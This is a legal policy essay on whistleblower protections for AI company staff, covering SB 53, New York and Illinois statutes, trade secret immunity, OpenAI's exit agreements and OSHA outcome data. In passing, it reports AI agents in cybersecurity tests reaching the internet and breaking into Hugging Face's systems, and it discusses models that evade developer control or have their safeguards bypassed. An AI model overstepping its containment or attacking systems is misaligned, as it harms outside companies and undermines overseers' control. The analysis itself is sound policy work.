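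The guidance came on 30 January 2026. According to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026), the new inspector general blamed the delay on the difficulty of classifying the material, a 43-day government shutdown and changes of staff. Gabbard's top lawyer didn't have clearance to read the complaint until 1 December. The inspector general hand-delivered it to congressional leaders on 2 February, more than eight months after the employee filed it. CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals* reports that Senator Mark Warner said the copy was so heavily redacted that he couldn't judge the complaint's credibility.

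The whistleblower's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, offered to brief lawmakers himself. Gabbard's office replied that he or his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material, according to AP's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026). Gabbard denied wrongdoing and said she had done all she could to get the complaint to Congress. Two inspectors general rejected the complaint's main allegation, so it may well have been weak, but a strong complaint would also have needed guidance from Gabbard's office. An AI law could avoid this problem by setting out public, standing instructions for delivering sensitive evidence, so that whistleblowers don't have to ask the people they are complaining about.

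The remedies for retaliation are weak too. Congress provided none in 1998 and added detailed protections only in 2014, after President Obama had introduced some by directive. Contractors weren't covered until 2018. Edward Snowden, a contractor who leaked classified documents to the press in 2013, said the official channels didn't protect people in his position. DeVine argues that staff who distrust the official process are more likely to go around it, so a weak channel can cause the leaks that restriction is meant to prevent.

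An agency can defend a dismissal by showing that, more likely than not, it would have dismissed the whistleblower even without the report. Nuclear companies and airlines must meet the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence. A whistleblower who loses her agency's internal review has 60 days to request an outside panel, but the inspector general decides whether to convene one, according to *What Are My IC Protections?*, a guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). If a panel is convened, the U.S. Code gives it 270 days to finish. DeVine notes that under the 2012 directive the agency must consider the panel's recommendation but may reject it.

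Courts offer little help. Just Security's *New Ruling Shows How Few Options There Are for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* describes a CIA officer who sued over how inspectors general handled his retaliation case. A federal judge dismissed the suit. POGO's *Fact Sheet* calls the protections "exceedingly difficult to take advantage of".

Two features of the procedure would do particular harm if Congress copied them for AI. First, the definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and an AI company could describe almost any safety warning as a difference of opinion about acceptable risk. Second, the urgent-concern form that ODNI provides is only for current staff and contractors, but many AI whistleblowers have spoken up only after leaving their jobs.

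### Trade secrets and lawful dangers

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 similarly restricts recipients but protects the person who reports to them much more firmly. Its immunity, in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, covers confidential reports to officials and lawyers, as well as secrets in court filings made under seal. It applies to claims under both federal and state trade secret law.

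*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019), a law review article, uses the term "trusted intermediaries" for the government officials and lawyers whom staff may tell under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Officials have a legal duty to protect trade secrets, and lawyers have a professional duty of confidentiality. The act gives no immunity for telling a journalist, an academic or a watchdog group, and it does not excuse breaking into files. A tester who already has the transcripts for her work is in a better position than a colleague who opens a restricted folder to find them.

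Contractors and consultants qualify for the immunity too. Employers must mention the immunity, or a policy that explains it, in any confidentiality contract. An employer that doesn't can still sue the employee, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a dismissed manager who sued her former employer. The company countersued, partly because she had given trade secrets to her lawyer, and the court held that she was immune.

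The immunity covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. The tester could perhaps show the transcripts to a lawyer to find out whether the company had broken a law she didn't know about, but she would need to suspect a violation first. SB 53 has made that easier at the largest developers by requiring them to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A tester at one of those companies who thinks a release breached its framework can now report a suspected violation. If the framework allowed the release, the immunity still doesn't cover her report.

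She is more likely to be sued than imprisoned. The main criminal offence of stealing trade secrets requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and a person warning the government about a weapon would rarely have that intent. But a company could sue her for misappropriation and for breach of her confidentiality contract. The immunity covers only trade secret law, so a contract claim might survive it.

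Wilson and colleagues propose extending the immunity to information about a significant risk to public welfare, while keeping the ban on telling the public. Congress could do this by adding "or a substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security" after "violation of law". The recipients would stay the same, so companies would have no new reason to fear rivals reading their secrets. Wilson and colleagues also note that federal rules on hazardous chemicals already make employers share trade secrets with accident investigators and safety auditors, who may have to sign confidentiality agreements.

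Katyal points out that a company that fears disclosure may show its secrets to fewer staff, and staff can't report what they haven't seen. In AI safety, for example, a tester might learn that a model failed but not why. A change in wording wouldn't remove this problem.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, even on the basis of public facts, and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who didn't sign within 60 days could lose equity they had already earned. Even those who kept their equity had reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it was a private company and they could usually sell their shares only in sales it organised.

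Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as its systems became more powerful. By refusing, he risked equity that made up most of his family's wealth. The news site Vox reported on the agreements in mid-May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to equity. Vox then published company documents signed by Altman that gave OpenAI broad power to take equity back. Within days the company told former staff that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have lost nothing by refusing, but he couldn't have known that at the time.

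On 4 June thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or take away vested benefits because of such criticism.
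2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns about risk with those bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

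The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted people to remain free to go to the public. Supporters of restriction could agree to the first principle and most of the second. The dispute is over the fourth, which would let an employee decide that the official process had failed and then publish company secrets.

In July, lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC. Besides the claim about misleading investors, they alleged that the company's contracts required staff to waive whistleblower awards and to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI said it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Wilson and colleagues described the complaint as unresolved in June 2025, and no settlement or charge appears to have followed. The SEC often closes investigations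 without announcing it, so outsiders can't tell whether it rejected the complaint or is still considering it.

Wilson and colleagues also complained that OpenAI had said only that it didn't "prohibit" reports to law enforcement, without promising not to punish staff who made them. The company's 2026 policy does protect reports to government bodies, but OpenAI could change it at any time.

### Rule 21F-17 and an AI equivalent

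The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. The rule forbids anyone to "impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such communication breaks the rule.

The SEC doesn't have to show that a contract silenced anyone. In its first case, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could be fired for discussing the matter outside the company without its lawyers' permission. The SEC knew of no one the warning had stopped. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower awards. Its largest fine under the rule alone was $18 million in 2024, against a part of JPMorgan that had made some clients sign restrictive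 settlements.

Rule 21F-17 is stronger than declaring a contract unenforceable, as the AI WPA's ban on waivers would do. An unenforceable clause can still frighten an employee who doesn't know the law or can't afford to test it, and a company that uses one risks little. Under Rule 21F-17, the regulator can fine a company for the contract itself, without waiting for an employee to sue. LawAI criticised an early version of SB 53 for banning only company rules and policies against whistleblowing, which might have left individual contracts untouched. The version California enacted also covers contracts.

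An AI equivalent would forbid hindering anyone from telling a designated authority about a possible violation of law or a substantial danger from an AI model. It should specifically ban the methods that OpenAI's critics complained about: requiring the company's consent, making staff waive an award, and tying vested equity to silence. Former staff, contractors and outside testing firms would need the same freedom. An agency would need to enforce the rule with penalties for each contract, because a single fine the size of KBR's would be less than three months' median pay for one Anthropic engineer.

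Such a rule fits well with restricting who may be told. Rule 21F-17 protects only conversations with the SEC, so companies may still forbid staff to give confidential information to the press. An AI company could likewise keep most of its confidentiality agreement if it added a clear exception for reports to the authorities.

### Whether to protect going public

European Union law goes further. Its 2019 whistleblower directive protects someone who goes public after the authorities fail to take appropriate action on her report in time. She can go public without reporting to them first if she reasonably believes the breach may pose an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", or that the authorities are likely to fail because, for example, they are colluding with the company. But the information must concern a breach of EU law in certain fields, so the directive wouldn't protect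 a European tester who disclosed a danger that broke no law. The directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place. Katyal adds that EU trade secret law has its own exceptions for journalism and for revealing misconduct in the public interest.

Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure where the danger is grave or the authorities persistently fail to act. In July 2026 they advised against seeking such protection in US law because they consider it unprecedented there. They are broadly right about the corporate statutes on which the AI WPA draws. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that section 806 didn't protect two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a newspaper.

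US federal employees can be legally protected when they report a danger to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, learned that his agency planned to save money by taking marshals off certain long-distance flights, shortly after it had warned them of a possible hijacking plot. He told a reporter, members of Congress objected, and the agency dropped the plan. It later dismissed him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for MacLean by seven votes to two, because his disclosure had broken only the agency's own regulations and no statute specifically prohibited it.

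MacLean's case supports both sides, since he told potential hijackers which flights would be unguarded but also got the guards put back. Going public worked because the agency could reverse its decision almost immediately. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers could likewise withdraw it or block a way around its safeguards within hours of a news story. If the company had released the weights for anyone to download, it couldn't recall them, and publicity would mainly show attackers what to look for.

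Wilson and colleagues quote a survey in which one AI employee said that anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent and serious concerns, though this person would rather have used a proper channel. Another believed that approaching the government would break the company's confidentiality agreement. People who feel this way are likely to leak or stay silent regardless of the statute's rules on journalists, unless the official route becomes easier to trust.

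Congress could protect a narrower kind of public statement. If a designated office had done nothing by a fixed deadline, the tester could say publicly that she had reported a serious danger and that nobody had acted. She could not publish the bypass, the transcripts or any trade secret. Lawmakers and reporters could then press the office for an answer. Attackers would learn very little, though some readers would guess which product she meant. The deadline would have to be short for a model already on sale.

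### Advice without disclosure

An employee who isn't sure whether a result is dangerous may want an expert's opinion before she reports it. AIWI runs a service for this called Third Opinion. Ganz and Koch explain that an insider uses a secure platform to ask a question anonymously of independent experts, whom she and AIWI choose together. She is supposed to leave out confidential information. A tester, for example, might ask how much help a model would have to give before a specialist would consider it a serious biological risk, without mentioning her employer or its model's output.

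Psst, a non-profit, deals with a different problem, which is that several employees may each know part of a story without knowing about one another. Wilson and colleagues say this happened at Boeing, which found it easier to dismiss complaints one at a time. Psst lets people deposit what they know and helps them decide what to do with it. If a tester and a security engineer at the same company deposited related concerns, their accounts together could make a much stronger report than either alone.

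Both services fit the restrictive view, because they can help people report to the right place and disclose less detail. But a tester who asks a general question will get only a general answer, and an expert who can't see the transcripts can't tell her whether she has misread them. A very specific question may also identify her, since few people work on any one test.

The law offers little protection for such conversations. An outside scientist is neither an official nor a lawyer, so the trade secret immunity doesn't cover what an employee tells him. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni suggests that staff can get into trouble even when they believe they have shared nothing secret. Asking a lawyer first is safer, and AIWI keeps a list of lawyers and support groups, some of whom work for free. Congress could let a designated office approve outside experts in advance and treat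 a confidential conversation with one of them as a report to the office.

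## How serious a danger must be before reporting it is protected

A whistleblower must show that the law protects her kind of report before a court will consider whether the company retaliated. Some laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, others protect reports of serious danger, and California's SB 53 protects reports of danger only if the danger could become catastrophic. Supporters of anti-retaliation protections for AI staff generally want the serious danger standard because so few laws apply to AI models. Companies worried about their secrets have pressed for a narrower standard.

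### California's two statutes

California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects an employee with "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. According to FindLaw's copy of the text, it also protects workers who refuse to take part in illegal activity, workers whose boss suspects they may report something, and relatives of a whistleblower who work for the same employer. But it doesn't stop a company from punishing someone who breaches the confidentiality of its trade secrets, so even a tester who had found a violation would take a risk by attaching her transcripts to her report.

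SB 53 added a separate chapter to the Labor Code in January 2026. It lets some staff report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

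- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The tester's finding fits the first route well, but her company could argue that the help was not expert-level, or rely on an exclusion for information already available elsewhere in similar form. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 53* (2025) links the definition to advice that lawmakers should focus on what a model adds to existing tools such as search engines. The tester would therefore have a much better case if she had compared the model's answers with what a novice could find online.

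Cyber testers are worse off. The Institute for Law & AI's review, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, points out that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large it is. If a criminal gang used a model to shut down a city's hospitals, the attack wouldn't count because the gang would be directing it. The act's list of routes to harm therefore leaves out the main dual-use danger in cybersecurity, which is that a model helps human attackers.

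LawAI also objects to the numbers. An employee can rarely calculate how many people a new danger might kill, and a danger that could kill 50 people falls just short. The act also doesn't count harms that build up across separate incidents, even if the total runs to hundreds of deaths.

SB 53 helps more people through its other rules. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and not make misleading statements about its compliance. Developers must also report certain safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Breaking any of these rules is a violation of law, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5. LawAI considers this increase in reportable violations the act's main achievement for whistleblowers.

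But if most staff can report only breaches of the framework, the company has a reason to promise less in it. Before SB 53 took its final form, Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers that protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. A dispute in February 2026 showed how much the wording of a framework matters. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only in narrower circumstances.

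The act covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 LawAI could identify two such developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic evidently considers itself covered too, since it published a compliance framework under the act in December 2025. Staff at a company that keeps its computing figures secret may not know whether the act protects them.

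### Who may report a danger in California

SB 53's danger clause applies only to a "covered employee", defined in the act as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower wording to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

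Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies wanted to protect their trade secrets. He added that if the law protected more people, more might use it unfairly. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes.

Trade secrets are a weak reason for excluding contractors. SB 53 protects only reports made to officials or within the company, and it exempts staff reports from the state's public records law. A contractor who told the attorney general about a dangerous model would expose no more secrets than an employee who did the same.

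SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a *risk*, so the tester needn't wait for an attack. The Public Press states in a table that the act doesn't protect reports made before harm occurs, but the act's text contradicts this. Although most "critical safety incidents" require actual harm, the list of these incidents determines which employees the danger clause covers and which incidents the company must report, not what a covered employee may report.

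LawAI suggests that a court could read the definition broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. The tester should qualify under either reading. An engineer who hears about her results in a meeting probably wouldn't, and would then be protected only when reporting a violation.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and its responses each quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to sue for retaliation. LawAI notes that an honest employee with thin evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have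 no claim under the act if the company punished her. She might well lose her anonymity, because so few people qualify to use the channel and the act doesn't forbid the company to try to identify her.

No public evidence yet shows how staff have used the act. California's attorney general doesn't have to produce annual summaries of their reports until January 2027, and no lawsuit under the new chapter appears to have become public. The lack of known lawsuits may mean that the act has deterred retaliation, or that few people know about or trust it.

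### New York and Illinois

New York protects more people and covers less serious dangers. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers any practice that a worker reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths and applies to every industry. According to FindLaw's copy of the law, a worker must normally tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem before going to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and won't act. The tester's managers knew her results and released the model anyway, so she could go straight to the government.

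New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, does not change this. The Act has no whistleblower provisions, but AI staff in the state can use section 740. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that New York has no whistleblower provisions, which is true only of the Act. The Act does give staff more to report. The firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. A worker who believed that her company had failed to do so could report a violation of law.

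Illinois uses the same danger standard, but its statute, *740 ILCS 174/15*, requires only a "good faith belief" in the danger or violation. Until 2025 the state required reasonable cause to believe that the employer had broken a law. National Law Review expected the new test to make claims easier, though the state's courts hadn't yet defined it. If an honest belief is enough, a tester who misread her results might be protected in Illinois but not in New York.

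In July 2026 Illinois also enacted SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 already requires the same, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois rule as an improvement. SB 315 is more distinctive in requiring a yearly audit by an outside firm, which would provide something to check an employee's report against. It also amends the state's general whistleblower law and requires companies to tell staff about their rights, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*.

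### Federal staff and government contractors

The phrase "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which New York and Illinois use, comes from federal civil service law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of such a danger, a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, or an abuse of authority. It doesn't apply to private companies.

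Two other federal statutes do, if the company has a federal contract or grant. Title 10, section 4701 of the US Code covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA, and title 41, section 4712 covers those of civilian agencies. Both also cover subcontractors.

Neither statute expressly requires the employee to work on the government contract herself. Both tie waste, mismanagement and violations of law to a federal contract or grant, but their wording does not tie a substantial and specific danger to one. Read literally, they could protect a tester at a company with one federal contract who reports a danger from the model the company sells to the public. A court might still infer that the danger must relate to a contract or grant, since these laws mainly exist to protect public spending.

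Her company could also deny that it holds a contract. The Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to the Public Press. The department made the OpenAI award to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector, and described the award as an "other transaction agreement", an arrangement designed to avoid many of the rules on government contracts. A tester employed by another part of OpenAI might have to argue that the agreement is a contract and that her employer is a party to it. Both statutes also exclude much work for the intelligence agencies.

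Some AI staff therefore probably already have federal protection without knowing it. But they would have to win several untested arguments to prove it, and relying on those arguments without talking to a lawyer would put their careers at risk. Congress could remove most of the doubt by stating that any funding agreement counts and that the danger doesn't have to arise from the funded work.

### How courts read "substantial and specific danger"

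The leading case began with a road. In December 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that her force was short of officers. Two often patrolled a busy parkway instead of the recommended four, and accidents there had increased. Her agency suspended her and later dismissed her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said that the board hearing her case had applied the wrong test, and told it to consider three factors:

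- Likelihood. The law doesn't protect a report of harm that could happen only under "speculative or improbable conditions".
- Timing. A harm expected soon is more specific than one in the distant future.
- Severity. The worse the possible consequences, the more substantial the danger.

Chambers won a second appeal in 2010, and the board ordered her reinstatement the next year. State courts don't have to follow the test when interpreting their own statutes, but they may well consider it.

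Road accidents suit this test because they happen often and police count them. The tester has no similar record, because nobody has yet used her model in an attack. Before anyone is harmed, someone must want to build a weapon, get past the safeguards, succeed in the laboratory and release the result. Suppose she gives each of these four steps a one in five chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance of an attack is then one in 625. If the attack would kill a million people, the average toll is 1,600 deaths, far more than a badly patrolled road causes. A court that considered only likelihood could still call the danger speculative.

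The tester's best answer may be an example that a Senate committee gave in 1978, when Congress first protected federal employees who reported such dangers. The committee thought the law should protect a nuclear engineer who reported that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an environmental official who complained that the agency wasn't doing enough. The engineer wouldn't have to show that a meltdown was likely, because the failure of an important safeguard was danger enough. The tester could similarly report that a particular safeguard on a particular model doesn't work, without estimating the odds of an attack.

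Courts have also limited the kind of harm that counts. In a case published by Leagle, a New York court held that an employer's alleged failure to check whether applicants could legally work didn't endanger public health or safety. At the time, Section 740 required such a danger even when the employer had broken a law. According to a later ruling on the New York Courts website, judges routinely dismissed claims for this reason until the legislature widened the law. New York now protects workers who report any legal violation, but those who can't name one must still report a danger to health or safety to be protected.

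### The tester's report under each law

The table assumes that the tester reports to a legally recognised authority, works in the relevant state or sector, and does not initially know of any violation of the law.

| Law | What she must believe | Would it protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | The company broke a law | Only if the release also broke a rule, such as SB 53's duty to follow the company's framework |
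| California SB 53 | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Probably, if the help is expert-level and goes beyond public information |
| New York section 740 | A violation, or a substantial and specific danger | Probably |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | The same, held in good faith | Very probably |
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | A violation, a substantial and specific danger, or serious mismanagement | Probably, if she were a civil servant |
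| Federal contractor statutes | Similar grounds | Possibly, if her employer has a qualifying contract or grant |
| Nuclear, aviation and finance statutes | A violation of that industry's rules, or fraud | No |
| AI WPA (proposed) | A violation, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Probably |

In California, where most leading American AI companies are based, SB 53 has improved protection for employees who report dangers. An employee might still prefer Illinois law, because she would have to prove less and wouldn't have to estimate how many people might die.

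### The engineer who foresaw the Hugging Face attack

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had noticed that agents in cybersecurity tests could reach the internet, a month before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Suppose also that she had warned California's attorney general that the agents might attack another company, and that OpenAI had then fired her.

Her fear fits SB 53 almost exactly, since the law's list of routes to harm includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and a model that evades its developer's control. But the danger must also reach the law's threshold, and as far as is publicly known, the real attack killed nobody and caused nothing close to $1 billion in damage. She could reply that the test is what she had reason to expect, and that agents able to enter one company's systems might have entered a hospital's or a power grid's. She would need evidence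 that the agents could do enough harm to reach the threshold. If she had warned only of the harm that later occurred, her report would probably not be protected.

She would also have to be a covered employee. She has a good argument that she addressed the risk of a critical safety incident if she was responsible for keeping the agents contained, but not if she came across the problem while fixing something else.

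A broken rule would be a better basis for her claim. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI had promised a form of containment in its framework and she could see it was missing, she could report a breach regardless of how much damage was likely. Hacking law would help her less, because computer crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and nobody had broken into anything before the attack.

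She would probably not meet New York's danger standard either, because a break-in at a software company mainly threatens data and money, and section 740 covers dangers to health and safety. Illinois law would be a little more promising, because an honest belief that the agents could endanger people might be enough. The federal contractor statutes have the same limit as New York's, and there is also doubt about which agreements count.

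The engineer has a stronger case than the tester on two of the *Chambers* factors, because she has found a specific hole in a test that is about to run, which makes the harm fairly likely and close. But that harm may not be severe, whereas the tester fears something terrible that may never happen. The standard was made for roads and reactors and is easiest to apply to dangers that are both likely and physical, and neither woman can be sure of meeting it. Adding "security" to "health or safety" would help the engineer. The AI WPA adds national security, which might cover her, but its separate clause on security lapses concerns the theft of AI technology rather than the escape of a model.

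### Contractors, outside testers and duty speech

The Public Press writes that contractors often outnumber staff in the AI industry. LawAI suggests that a contractor who tests models full time for one California developer might persuade a court that she is really an employee. Section 1102.5 can also apply to a business that gets its workers from a labour agency, so an agency worker may have a claim against the developer if it retaliates against her for reporting a violation. SB 53's danger clause has no similar wording.

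New York's law expressly covers individual independent contractors who employ nobody. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* covers contract workers unless they are free from the company's control, work outside its usual business or premises, and have an established business of their own. It would cover a freelance tester who uses the developer's office and follows its instructions, but probably not a consultant with several clients and her own laboratory.

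Illinois protects an employee of a separate testing firm who reports a danger to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with her employer, as long as the supervisor tells her employer. Her firm therefore could not lawfully punish her for warning the developer in this way. But the act does not stop the developer from ending its contract with the firm. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation firms either, whether they report a danger or help with a government investigation. A firm that depends on two or three developers for its income has good reason to soften its reports. Legislators could forbid developers to end a contract or withdraw access because of a protected report, and let both the firm and its staff sue.

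Laws also differ on whether they protect reports that are part of an employee's job. California's section 1102.5 protects a report "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", and New York's statute has an equivalent phrase. In 2023, in a case about unpaid wages, the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 protects a report even if the recipient already knew the information. An AI company sued under that section therefore couldn't defend itself by arguing that a tester was paid to find problems or had told her manager nothing new.

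SB 53's own chapter doesn't mention job duties. If a company argues that the legislature left them out deliberately, a court should reject the argument, because the danger clause covers only people whose job is to deal with these risks. Excluding the reports they make as part of that job would leave the clause with almost nothing to protect. Section 15 of the Illinois act doesn't mention job duties either, but how a court should treat the argument there is less clear.

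The federal Whistleblower Protection Act contains a rule that could work badly if adapted for AI. Since 2012 the Act has covered disclosures made in the normal course of duty, but an employee whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must also show that the agency acted in reprisal, a harder test than the usual one. This test probably doesn't apply to a government scientist who tests AI models, since a dangerous result isn't wrongdoing. An AI law that copied the rule but replaced "wrongdoing" with "risk" would put the extra burden on safety testers, the people most likely to find a danger.

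### Protecting any report that would reduce the risk

A much broader rule would protect any report that an employee reasonably believes would lower the chance of a catastrophe. This is attractive for AI because the tester would only have to explain why the government could better prevent an attack if it knew what she knew. She wouldn't have to show that an attack was likely or estimate how many people would die.

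But almost anyone worried about AI could meet this test. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, several hundred experts, including the heads of major AI companies, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Given that support, an employee could reasonably believe that anything that slowed her company would make the world safer. She might then claim protection for giving a regulator the company's product plans or research ideas. Even if her worry were sincere and correct, her report would give officials nothing to check.

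The rule would also require her to predict what officials would do. If the office she contacted had no biologists, her company could argue that she had no reason to expect her report to help, so staff would have weaker protection where the government was poorly prepared.

The worry about mistaken reports is easier to answer, at least when the reports are confidential. Protecting the tester's job doesn't oblige anyone to believe her or withdraw the model. A mistaken report takes up officials' time and may require the company to explain itself, but people may die if she stays silent about a real danger. That difference justifies a lower threshold than SB 53's for confidential reports, though it gives much less support to protecting mistaken claims made in public.

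Better wording could lower the threshold without protecting every general fear. Bullock and Arnold quote a 2025 Colorado bill that would have protected reports of activities that "pose a substantial risk to public safety or security", even if the developer had broken no law. "Security" would probably cover the engineer's warning, and "risk" suits the tester's uncertainty better than "danger". A legislature could add that a low probability doesn't defeat a claim when the possible harm is very large. It could also require the report to contain specific facts about an identified model, test or safeguard. The tester and the engineer could easily meet that requirement, but a colleague who reported only that AI was advancing too fast could not.

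## Whether legal protection stops retaliation

Suppose the law protects the tester's report and the company dismisses her anyway. The law's value to her depends on her chance of winning, how long the case takes and how much she would recover. Its value to her colleagues is harder to measure because it depends on how many managers leave a critic alone for fear of a lawsuit.

### How often employees win

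OSHA, which investigates retaliation for the Labor Department, would probably handle her complaint under the AI WPA. OSHA breaks down its published decisions by statute, and the latest cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2023. The table combines six years of these decisions.

| Outcome, fiscal years 2018–2023 | All statutes | Sarbanes-Oxley | AIR21 (aviation) | Section 211 (nuclear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
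| Decisions | 19,003 | 803 | 484 | 159 |
| OSHA ruled for the employee | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Settlement | 24.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% | 27.0% |
| Dismissal of the complaint | 56.9% | 58.0% | 68.2% | 57.2% |
| Employee left for federal court | 1.7% | 11.1% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Employee withdrew | 16.3% | 10.3% | 12.4% | 10.7% |

OSHA seldom rules for the employee. In fiscal 2023 it upheld two of 114 complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, two of 66 under the aviation law AIR21, and none of the 16 nuclear complaints. Employees do better than these rulings suggest, because a company that expects to lose has good reason to settle first. With settlements included, about a quarter of all complainants got something, as did about a fifth of those under Sarbanes-Oxley or AIR21. The data don't show how much they got, which could range from a job restored with full back pay to a few thousand dollars paid to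 end a nuisance complaint.

The table also leaves out complaints that OSHA never opened as cases. In fiscal 2025 OSHA received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 cases, although some of the unopened complaints belonged with a different agency.

Employees did little better in the early years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations*, a 2007 law review article, examined every Labor Department decision from the act's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of initial decisions and 6.5% of appeals. The D&O Diary, a blog on company directors' liability, counts 361 initial decisions, so about 13 employees won at that stage.

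By May 2011 OSHA had ruled for employees 21 times and dismissed 1,211 complaints, according to figures obtained by the Center for Public Integrity (2011), an investigative news organisation. Leaving out settlements, the employees' success rate was 1.7% in that period and 1.9% from 2018 to 2023. In July 2010, too late to affect most of the cases decided by May 2011, Congress doubled the time allowed for filing a complaint and extended the act to staff of subsidiaries. In 2014 the Supreme Court extended it to employees of a public company's contractors. Wider coverage didn't visibly improve an employee's chance of a favourable ruling from OSHA, though some of the stronger new claims may have settled or gone to court.

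### Weak claims and weak procedure

Corporate defence lawyers told the Center for Public Integrity that employees lose their cases because their complaints are weak. Some certainly are. For example, an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work can report a problem first and then call the dismissal retaliation.

But Moberly found that most cases ended before anyone had considered why the employer acted. Labor Department judges held that over 95% of cases failed to meet a legal condition, according to his finding as quoted by the consulting firm Fulcrum Inquiry (2008). For example, the law didn't cover the employee's company or the kind of misconduct she reported, or she had missed the deadline, which was then 90 days. She could lose on any of these grounds even if her boss had admitted in an email that he was punishing her for the report.

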